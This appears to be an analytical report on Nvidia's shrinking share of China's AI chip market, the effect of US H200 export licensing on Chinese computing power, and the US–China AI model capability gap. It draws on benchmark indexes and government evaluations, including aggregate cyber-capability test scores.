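Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market is falling quickly, according to IDC's figures. The 2026 figures come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) and 劉's *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (2026). The 2025 figures in the table are estimates based on IDC's reported growth rates and annual totals.

| AI chips shipped in China | Nvidia | Huawei | All others | Total |
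|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 million | Over 0.3 million | 0.4 million | 1.9 million |
| Second half of 2025 | 1.0 million | 0.5 million | 0.6 million | 2.1 million |
| First half of 2026 | 0.68 million | 0.57 million | 0.76 million | 2.0 million |

Over the year, Nvidia's half-yearly shipments fell by about 530,000 chips, while all other companies' combined shipments rose by about 640,000. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip company, shipped about 100,000 chips in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as the 116,000 it shipped in all of 2025. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, grew much less, shipping about 140,000 in the first half of 2026 compared with 265,000 in all of 2025.

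Other firms also expected foreign suppliers to lose market share, but their estimates vary widely, perhaps because they count different products. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's share at about 40 percent in 2025, compared with IDC's 55 percent, and expected it to fall to 8 percent in 2026. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, expected the combined share of all foreign suppliers to fall from 34 to 21 percent. IDC's figures count every chip equally, whatever its speed, so they are a poor measure of each supplier's share of computing power.

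In the table, rivals gained roughly what Nvidia lost, which seems to support the argument for selling. Huawei's shipments also rose by more than half in the second half of 2025, soon after Washington stopped H20 sales in April. But Huawei must have planned much of that increase before it knew about the restriction, because an advanced chip takes several months to make and new production lines take longer.

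Some of Huawei's growth also relied on silicon made outside China. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes how Huawei used two little-known Chinese companies, Sophgo and PowerAir, to get processor silicon from TSMC in violation of US controls. Huawei's sales therefore overstate how fast Chinese manufacturing improved.

Licensed H200s explain little of Nvidia's remaining share. They made up at most about 36,000 of the 678,000 chips it shipped in the first half of 2026, or roughly 5 percent. IDC did not say which products made up the rest, or whether they included Blackwell chips such as the B200, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Many were probably weaker cards that needed no license. Some may have been older stock or chips that came through unofficial channels.

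These chips kept a large part of the Chinese market on CUDA even though there were almost no licensed sales. That weakens the case for licensing the H200 to keep China dependent on Nvidia, though developers of leading models may need faster chips than most of these to stay on Nvidia's platform.

### Beijing's support for Chinese chips

Chinese chipmakers had customers that Nvidia could not win even by cutting its prices. In 2025, local governments built computing centers across the country, many with implicit instructions to "buy Chinese", Khaleej Times reports. Beijing also had a rule that it could enforce but had not. Energy efficiency standards that the National Development and Reform Commission introduced in 2024 technically barred new H20 installations, according to Rhodium Group.

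Beijing did not reduce this support when Washington offered better chips. In the week of Trump's H200 announcement, Bloomberg reported that China was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its chip industry.

China's 2026 import policy allowed in some H200s for training but favored domestic processors for inference, which further protected Chinese chipmakers. The H200 mostly filled a gap in Huawei's product range, and Washington could not change that by approving more export licenses.

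On December 12, 2025, before Nvidia had shipped any H200s under the new policy, Sacks said that taking market share from Huawei had been "part of our calculation", but that the Chinese government had "figured that out".

Rhodium Group had warned in July that the American policy could strengthen Beijing's reasons to support its chipmakers. If Washington allows exports of better chips whenever Chinese chips improve, each Chinese advance also gives China access to a better American chip. The H200 offer followed this pattern, although US officials had other reasons too, including Nvidia's lobbying.

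### How strong is the software lock-in?

Patel doubted that CUDA could keep developers on Nvidia's chips for long, pointing out that Anthropic also runs its models on Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. Huang replied that models optimized for Nvidia run worse on other hardware. Both claims can be true. Switching takes a lot of engineering, which a large developer can do if it cannot get enough Nvidia chips, while a small one may have to wait until someone else has done the work.

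Huawei is trying to make it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips to its own. Rhodium Group reports that Huawei was developing software to run CUDA-based models on its Ascend chips while improving its own platform, CANN. Huawei had done something similar with phones. Its HarmonyOS operating system ran Android apps while developers wrote new ones for it, and in 2024 Huawei released a version that no longer supported Android apps.

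Lock-in to Nvidia appears strongest in training. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's, while using Huawei's for inference. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own chips that year, but its engineers could fix hardware and software faults that most customers cannot. Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models in July 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

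For inference, developers were switching faster. IDC divides AI chips into graphics processors (GPUs), the most widely used type for training, and other accelerators, which are often specialized for tasks such as running finished models. In the first half of 2026, shipments of the other accelerators rose by almost 80 percent to 1.02 million, passing GPU shipments for the first time, 劉 reports. GPU shipments fell by 26 percent.

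Software alone cannot explain this difference, because training also needs fast, reliable links between thousands of chips. DeepSeek might have failed on Huawei's hardware even with perfect software. If hardware was the main problem, keeping developers on CUDA would protect Nvidia's position less than Huang suggests, because they would switch once Huawei's chips and links were good enough. ABC News reports that by mid-2026, analysts considered Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures.

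### Which US policy pushed buyers toward Chinese chips?

In May 2026, Huang said that the export controls had pushed Chinese AI companies toward domestic suppliers and that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026).

The loosening may also have pushed China toward domestic chips. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Beijing stepped up its campaign against foreign chips after Lutnick's "addicted" remark.

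Sudden policy reversals like those over the H20 gave buyers another reason to switch to Chinese chips. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* lists unstable American supply as one cause of the shift, along with government policy and the growth of cloud computing.

Chinese chipmakers' market share rose, but strict controls, loosening and reversals could all have raised it, so it is unclear from the increase alone which mattered most. H20 sales were weak after licensing began in August 2025, which shows that by then the main obstacle to sales was Beijing, not the US controls.

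Huang could answer that Beijing was able to refuse the H20 only because earlier controls had given Chinese chipmakers time and customers. Rhodium Group partly agrees. It thinks the US could arguably have kept China dependent on its chips before October 2022, but not after showing that it would cut China off. On this view, the early controls helped China's chip industry, and later sales could not undo that. This can't be tested with the figures for 2025 and 2026, because they don't show how Huawei would have grown if the US had never introduced the controls.

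A long period in which Chinese companies could buy H200s freely would be a better test of the argument for selling, but neither government allowed one. IDC expected China's AI chip shipments to grow by 19 percent in 2026, which implies about 2.75 million chips in the second half. The roughly 96,000 H200s that Nvidia seems to have sold in the quarter to October would be about 3.5 percent of that, too few for any effect on Huawei's sales to be noticeable.

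## How much did the licensed chips add to China's computing power?

Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 added about 2 to 3 percent to China's total AI computing power and equaled less than half a percent of the US total. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong, China's total would rise by about 15 to 18 percent. When Washington approved the H200, analysts described much larger effects, mostly because they assumed China would take far more chips.

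### What analysts expected

Khan and colleagues published their forecast on December 7, 2025, the day before Trump's announcement. They compared how much computing power newly made chips would give each country in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, they expected the US to gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

The forecast started from what Chinese companies would spend on chips, plus up to $15 billion in government subsidies. It allowed for the H200 giving only 70 percent as much training performance per dollar as the B300, the best Blackwell chip. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites the Institute for Progress' estimate that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year without restrictions.

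The ranges are wide partly because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and Hopper chips cannot. A B300 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so the US lead looks much bigger if developers can use 4-bit numbers. In late 2025, Khan and colleagues knew of no leading company that had used this speedup to train a large model.

McGuire examined a scenario in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026. Those chips would make up about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produced that year, while Huawei's whole output would equal less than 3 percent of Nvidia's. China would get more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance could each have 750,000 of the chips. xAI's Colossus, then the largest AI data center, had the equivalent of 275,000, a little over a third as many.

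After BIS published its volume cap, McGuire estimated in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that it would allow about 1 million H200s. Those would raise the computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250 percent, compared with using Chinese chips alone. McGuire also warned that the same formula, applied to Blackwell, could allow 2.5 million GB300s the next year and an increase of over 1,000 percent.

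### Where the figure of 900,000 came from

The most widely repeated estimate of the cap, almost 900,000 chips, comes from CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). CNAS started from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. The H200 only reached customers in the second quarter of 2024, so CNAS took about 2 million of them to be H200s. It assumed that 85 percent went to the United States, and the rule lets China have half as many:

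2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

AMD's MI325X added about 40,000 H200-equivalents by the same method, for a total of 890,000.

The 85 percent figure is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems in which the US had about 75 percent of total performance and China 15 percent. Excluding China, the US share is roughly 85 percent. But that is the US share of all large AI systems in early 2025, and H200 buyers may have been distributed differently. Each ten-percentage-point change in the US share changes the cap by 100,000 H200s.

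*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, puts the cap at up to one million chips. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, repeats CNAS's figure of 890,000. CNAS also calculated that the cap would be 2.3 million H200-equivalents if the government approved the H100 and every other chip that met the rule's technical limits.

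BIS had approved 879,000 chips by May, which is close to CNAS's figure, but probably by coincidence. The approved chips included at least 150,000 from AMD, about five times as many as CNAS's method would allow for the MI325X, so some were probably a different AMD model, such as the MI308.

### How much China makes itself

Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 H100-equivalents on paper, compared with one for the H200.

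CNAS put China's domestic output for 2026 at 390,000 H100-equivalents, the average of two forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 230,000 H100-equivalents. Bloomberg expected 600,000 Ascend 910Cs plus 100,000 of the faster 910D, or about 560,000 H100-equivalents.

Output in 2026 may well be higher. IDC counted about 570,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half, a pace of 1.14 million a year. If all of them were 910Cs, a year's shipments would equal about 870,000 H100s. If all were the older 910B, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* rates at a third of an H100, they would equal 380,000. Huawei's newer 950PR is harder to convert to H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives it 2.8 times the H20's performance, but that comparison relies on 4-bit calculations, which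 the H20 cannot do.

Other Chinese companies add to this, but their chips vary too much to convert reliably into a common measure of computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts deliveries by all Chinese chipmakers at 1.65 million chips, about twice Huawei's 2025 shipments.

China's output is still small next to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. It expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined gap of about 100 to 1.

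### How much each country has in total

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the US and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes, according to Epoch AI. Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) reports that the US share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. It adds that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, but a smaller share of the computing power because many of its chips are weaker. McGuire found a similar gap in spending, with US cloud companies investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors.

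The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives slower recent growth, 2.6-fold in a year. At these rates, the world would have 33 to 41 million H100-equivalents by the end of October 2026. The US would have 24 to 29 million of them and China 3.3 to 4.1 million.

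China's total could be higher. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million, or 13 percent of the world's. These totals exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are counted in the countries where they are installed.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI puts that at 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center, which would therefore have the equivalent of about 1.16 million H100s.

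### The accounting

The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 paid for about 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, if each cost $25,000 to $30,000. In TPP, that is:

80,000 × 15,832 = 1.27 billion TPP

96,000 × 15,832 = 1.52 billion TPP

The 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong come to 9.5 billion TPP. The table shows both amounts as a percentage of each total.

| Compared with | 80,000–96,000 H200s sold | 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong |
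|---|---|---|
| China's domestic output in 2026 (390,000–870,000 H100-equivalents) | 9–25% | 69–154% |
| Colossus 2 (1.16 million) | 7–8% | 52% |
| China's total (3.3–4.1 million) | 2–3% | 15–18% |
| US total (24–29 million) | 0.3–0.4% | 2.1–2.5% |

Nvidia's best quarter of licensed sales gave China about as much computing power as one Huawei data center at Horinger. Those sales would have lowered the ratio of US to Chinese computing power from about 7.2 to 7.0. Releasing the Hong Kong chips would lower it to about 6.2. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it ships as much computing power as the whole Hong Kong stock every four weeks.

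The chips could matter more to a single developer than to the country. A company with 10,000 H200s, about what several large Chinese internet companies had received by November, would need around ten months to perform 10^26 training operations if it used 40 percent of the chips' 16-bit speed. BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for each of the largest buyers, which would cut the time to less than six weeks if all of them were H200s. Chips also speed up research between large training runs. Research used most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

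Licensed H200 sales through October, at most about 132,000 chips, were 15 percent of CNAS's estimated cap and 4 percent of McGuire's 3 million. The CNAS and McGuire figures were scenarios or legal limits, not predictions, but Khan and colleagues expected Chinese companies to remain eager buyers because China had no rival chip and had not restricted H200 imports. The companies did remain eager, but Beijing later restricted the imports. CNAS had already noted in January that Beijing was sending mixed signals.

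The forecast of a 21-to-49-fold US advantage without exports is also a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the sales, because China never depended on its own chips alone. Most of the Nvidia chips it received in early 2026 were not licensed H200s, and smugglers brought in more.

### Which assumptions change the answer most

The estimate depends mostly on the number of chips. The roughly 60,000 H200s that may have reached the mainland would have added less than 2 percent to China's total computing power, while the full 890,000 H200-equivalents allowed under CNAS's estimate of the cap would have added 22 to 27 percent. The price per chip matters much less, since a range of $25,000 to $30,000 changes the count by only a sixth.

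Domestic output is the next largest uncertainty. Estimates of it vary more than twofold depending on whether Huawei shipped mostly 910Bs or 910Cs, so the stock of chips in Hong Kong could equal anywhere from eight months to a year and a half of Chinese production.

The calculation also counts every licensed chip as an addition to China's computing power. If a company buys a licensed H200 instead of a smuggled one, it pays less, but China's computing power doesn't increase. Making H200s for China could also leave the US with fewer Blackwell chips, but that risk was smaller for H200s Nvidia had already made. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 of them in stock in January 2026, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*.

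Timing also matters, because a fixed number of chips becomes less important as everyone else adds more. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In January 2026, CNAS described its 890,000 H200-equivalents as twice the capacity of the world's largest data center. By November, the same number would have been about three-quarters of the capacity of Colossus 2. Beijing's delay therefore reduced how much the Hong Kong chips could improve China's position relative to the US.

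### What processing performance leaves out

TPP undervalues the H200 for inference. 600,000 H200s equal 240,000 to 264,000 of Nvidia's B200s by TPP, but 360,000 by memory bandwidth. Khan and colleagues found that the H200 provides about as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300, and 50 percent more bandwidth per chip than the Ascend 910C.

Nvidia links 72 Blackwell chips closely enough to run one model together with little delay, while its standard H200 systems link only eight. The difference matters most for large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and are often spread across many chips. Industry experts told Khan and colleagues that running such a model at typical speeds could cost 2.5 to 5 times as much on H200s. For many other inference tasks, the costs were about equal. A training cluster of H200s would cost about 50 percent more than an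 equally powerful one of B300s.

Epoch AI has begun to measure inference capacity in a way that includes memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Since the US gets most of the newest chips, its lead in running agents has probably grown faster than its lead measured in TPP.

**Software.** McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100, while its specifications imply 76 percent. The same discount would reduce CNAS's figure for domestic output from 390,000 H100-equivalents to about 310,000. H200s run Nvidia's software, which Chinese developers already know, so licensed chips are worth more relative to domestic ones than their TPP implies.

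**Power supply.** Chips add computing power only once they are installed in a data center with enough electricity. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need up to 765 megawatts before cooling, four and a half times the 170 megawatts available to the computers at Horinger. Even if Beijing let the chips in, mainland buyers would need time to install so many servers. But the H200s would use less electricity than Huawei's chips for the same work. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 for an H200 server, so a data center with a fixed power supply could get roughly 65 percent more processing performance from H200s.

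## Did the US–China capability gap narrow?

The gap narrowed a lot on public leaderboards but hardly at all on the broadest index of AI capability. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap fell from 10–15 percent in the year before mid-2026 to about 3 percent by October. On an index by Epoch AI, the best Chinese model was five to six months behind the US at the end of May 2025 and about six months behind at the end of August 2026. Chinese models came closest in mathematics, web page design and shorter coding tasks, and stayed far behind in hacking and long software projects. New US models released between September and November 2026 probably widened the gap again.

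### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design for comparing students who answered different questions. Each test gets a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch then gives each model the capability score that best predicts all its results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

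Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Those figures cover several years, so they can't show what happened after May 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for models released up to August 2026. The lag is the time since a US model first matched the best Chinese score.

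| End of | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (147.1) | DeepSeek-R1, May version (142.0) | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (150.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8) | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1) | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 8.0 | 6.7 |
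| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 5.2 | 5.9 |

The gap widened in late 2025 and then shrank to about where it began. Most scores are uncertain by two or three points, or roughly two months of progress, so small changes in the lag mean little.

China did most of its catching up before the US loosened its chip controls. Chinese developers took more than a year to match the first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, but DeepSeek-R1 passed OpenAI's o1-mini in January 2025, four months after o1-mini's release.

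### Converting points into months

The best US score has risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gap of eight points is about seven months:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points since January 2026, with an average lag of only four months.

The main reason is that US models were improving faster than average just before and during that period. The best score rose from 150.3 in early October 2025 to 161.7 in late April 2026, or 11.4 points in six and a half months. That is about 21 points a year, and at that pace eight points take less time:

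8 ÷ 21 × 12 = 4.6 months

In the same way, a car 100 meters behind another is fewer seconds behind when both cars drive faster. The rest of the difference is small and could come from how Epoch counts the lag, because companies release models at irregular intervals and the scores don't rise smoothly.

The four-month and seven-month figures also measure different gaps, so the lower figure is not evidence that China was catching up. The four-month figure compares open models with closed models since January 2026, while the seven-month figure compares Chinese models with US models since 2023. The two comparisons overlap because Chinese companies made most of the best open models in 2026. But Alibaba offered its Qwen3-Max only through its own service, and OpenAI and Google have published open models too.

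### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the US frontier.

CAISI also uses item response theory, in a simpler form. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

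p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's capability scale, where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, since they put V4 Pro level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI used different tests from DeepSeek, including private ones whose questions developers could not have trained on, and V4 Pro did much worse on these. It scored 44 percent on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, while GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results.

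CAISI's method is open to criticism. It gives five skills equal weight, and CAISI gave V4 Pro only one test of abstract reasoning, so that test counted for a fifth of the result. CAISI estimated one of the hacking scores from a sample of the tasks. Outsiders cannot repeat the private tests, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the answer. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

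Epoch's independent scores support CAISI's result for DeepSeek. They also put V4 Pro just below GPT-5, a lag of eight and a half months. But Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released four days before V4 Pro, scored higher on Epoch's index and was about five months behind. CAISI said only that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, so eight months is a better estimate of DeepSeek's lag than of China's.

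The lag was shorter in CAISI's next major evaluation. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, matched a US model from six months earlier. This suggests that the gap has narrowed somewhat since April, but part of the improvement may be because the new evaluation reported no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly.

### Percentage gaps on leaderboards

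Leaderboards rank models by their scores on a set of tests or by users' votes. Analysts often express the gap as the percentage by which the top Chinese score falls short of the top US score.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports two estimates of the US lead. Stanford University, in its annual AI Index, put the lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and said the gap had "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, put it at about 3 percent by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

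Bloomberg Intelligence's earlier figures put the gap at an average of 10 to 15 percent over the preceding year, 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The June figure followed the release of GLM-5.2, which reached first place worldwide in a ranking of coding by AI agents.

Percentages are a poor guide to the size of the gap because they depend on where the scale starts. In August 2026, Kimi K3 scored 3 percent below the best US model on Epoch's index, but a US model had passed that score almost six months earlier. The same percentage calculation would put the original GPT-4 only 22 percent behind a model released more than three years after it.

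Tests with a maximum score can also understate the leader's advantage. A leader close to 100 percent has little room to improve, so the gap shrinks as other models improve, even if the leader is still getting better at harder work. The fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's figure shows that Chinese models were catching up on the tests it used, but not that they had nearly caught up in general.

### How good was Kimi K3?

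Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time, and some analysts concluded from its release that China had caught up with the United States. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argued that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

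On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It ranked third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. It ranked first in front-end coding (building web pages and apps) on the voting site Arena AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*. It also matched Fable 5 at writing fast low-level code for AI chips, which helps developers do more research with the same hardware.

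In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's lag on two indexes. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, because K3 ranked between two US models released 37 and 49 days earlier, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. Epoch had not yet scored K3, so the blogger estimated its score, but the official score of 157.3 gives the same range.

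The indexes disagree mainly because they measure different skills. By the blogger's count, agent work and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, so it comes closer to measuring everyday usefulness. Epoch's index gives more credit for success on hard tests, where K3 was weaker. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot's 35 tests had a bias similar to that of the Artificial Analysis index. Twenty-four covered agents or images, and none covered hacking, biology or chemistry.

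These lags measure how long ago the US first reached China's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time China will need to reach the current US level, and it can be much longer if the US has just made a large advance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a powerful model, in April 2026. Moonshot's past rate of progress suggested that it would match that model in late December, a lag of about eight and a half months.

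### The joint hacking tests

A week after K3's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published tests of its hacking ability. One was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns partial credit for steps along the way. K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

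The difference was even larger for complete attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in an average of 20.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so the test shows what K3 could do to a small, badly protected company.

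These results were preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. The testers also switched off the safeguards that limit the public versions of the US models. This makes the comparison a fair test of ability, but it overstates how much more a US model could help a criminal, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The tests don't measure the lag in months, but earlier results suggest a minimum of nearly three. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent on ExploitBench, higher than K3's score, and it came out in April, nearly three months before K3. The setups may have differed slightly, since GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the joint tests than in the earlier ones.

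Before K3, UK AISI had found that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones in hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were only four to seven months behind. GLM-5.2 lagged less on short tasks, where it matched a model four months older, than on simulated network attacks, where it matched one almost seven months older.

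The two findings are compatible because GLM-5.2 had caught up with older US models, from November 2025 and February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that UK AISI had seen, and the institute warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would match them. K3 had not matched those advances three months later. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain why K3 did so much better on popular rankings, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

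### Models the public cannot use

All these comparisons cover only models that companies have released or let testers use. If US developers hold back stronger models, public scores make the US lead look smaller than it is.

Counting unreleased models can widen the measured US lead, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows. The company's staff had access to it from February 24, 2026, six weeks before it was announced. The blogger scaling01 estimates that it would score 161 on Epoch's index, with a range of 158 to 166. In late February, the best public US model scored 156.2 and the best Chinese model scored 148.2, a gap of 8 points. With Mythos Preview, the gap would have been about 13 points. No public US model reached 161 until GPT-5.5 Pro in late April, two months after the staff got access to Mythos Preview. The blogger cautions that the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic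 later announced.

Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, so only the difference between the two countries' release delays matters. That difference probably favors the US. scaling01 thinks that American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly, which could add a month to their delay, and that uncertainty about US rules was holding up their most capable models.

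Governments can also take models off the market. *网友提问"中国大模型何时达到Fable级别？* (鲍, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a license before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and that Anthropic cut off access to both worldwide. That month, GLM-5.2 ranked first among the models available worldwide on Code Arena, which ranks models on web coding using blind votes. Fable 5's absence would have made it easier for a Chinese model to rank first.

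### After the new US models

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, scored 166 on Epoch's index. That is almost nine points above Kimi K3, up from a gap of five points in August. Part of the increase may come from updates to the index, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about a point over the same period. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also released newer models, which may have narrowed the gap.

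In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The models took the top two places on the Artificial Analysis index, with 65 and 62 points, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.

The newest comparison that includes Chinese models from that month is GDPx, a test by SemiAnalysis. It has 206 tasks from 11 fields in which the firm expects AI to matter most, including chip design, biology, finance and AI research itself. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reported these results on November 26:

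| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 19.3% |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 16.4% |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10.9% |
| 6 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 10.1% |

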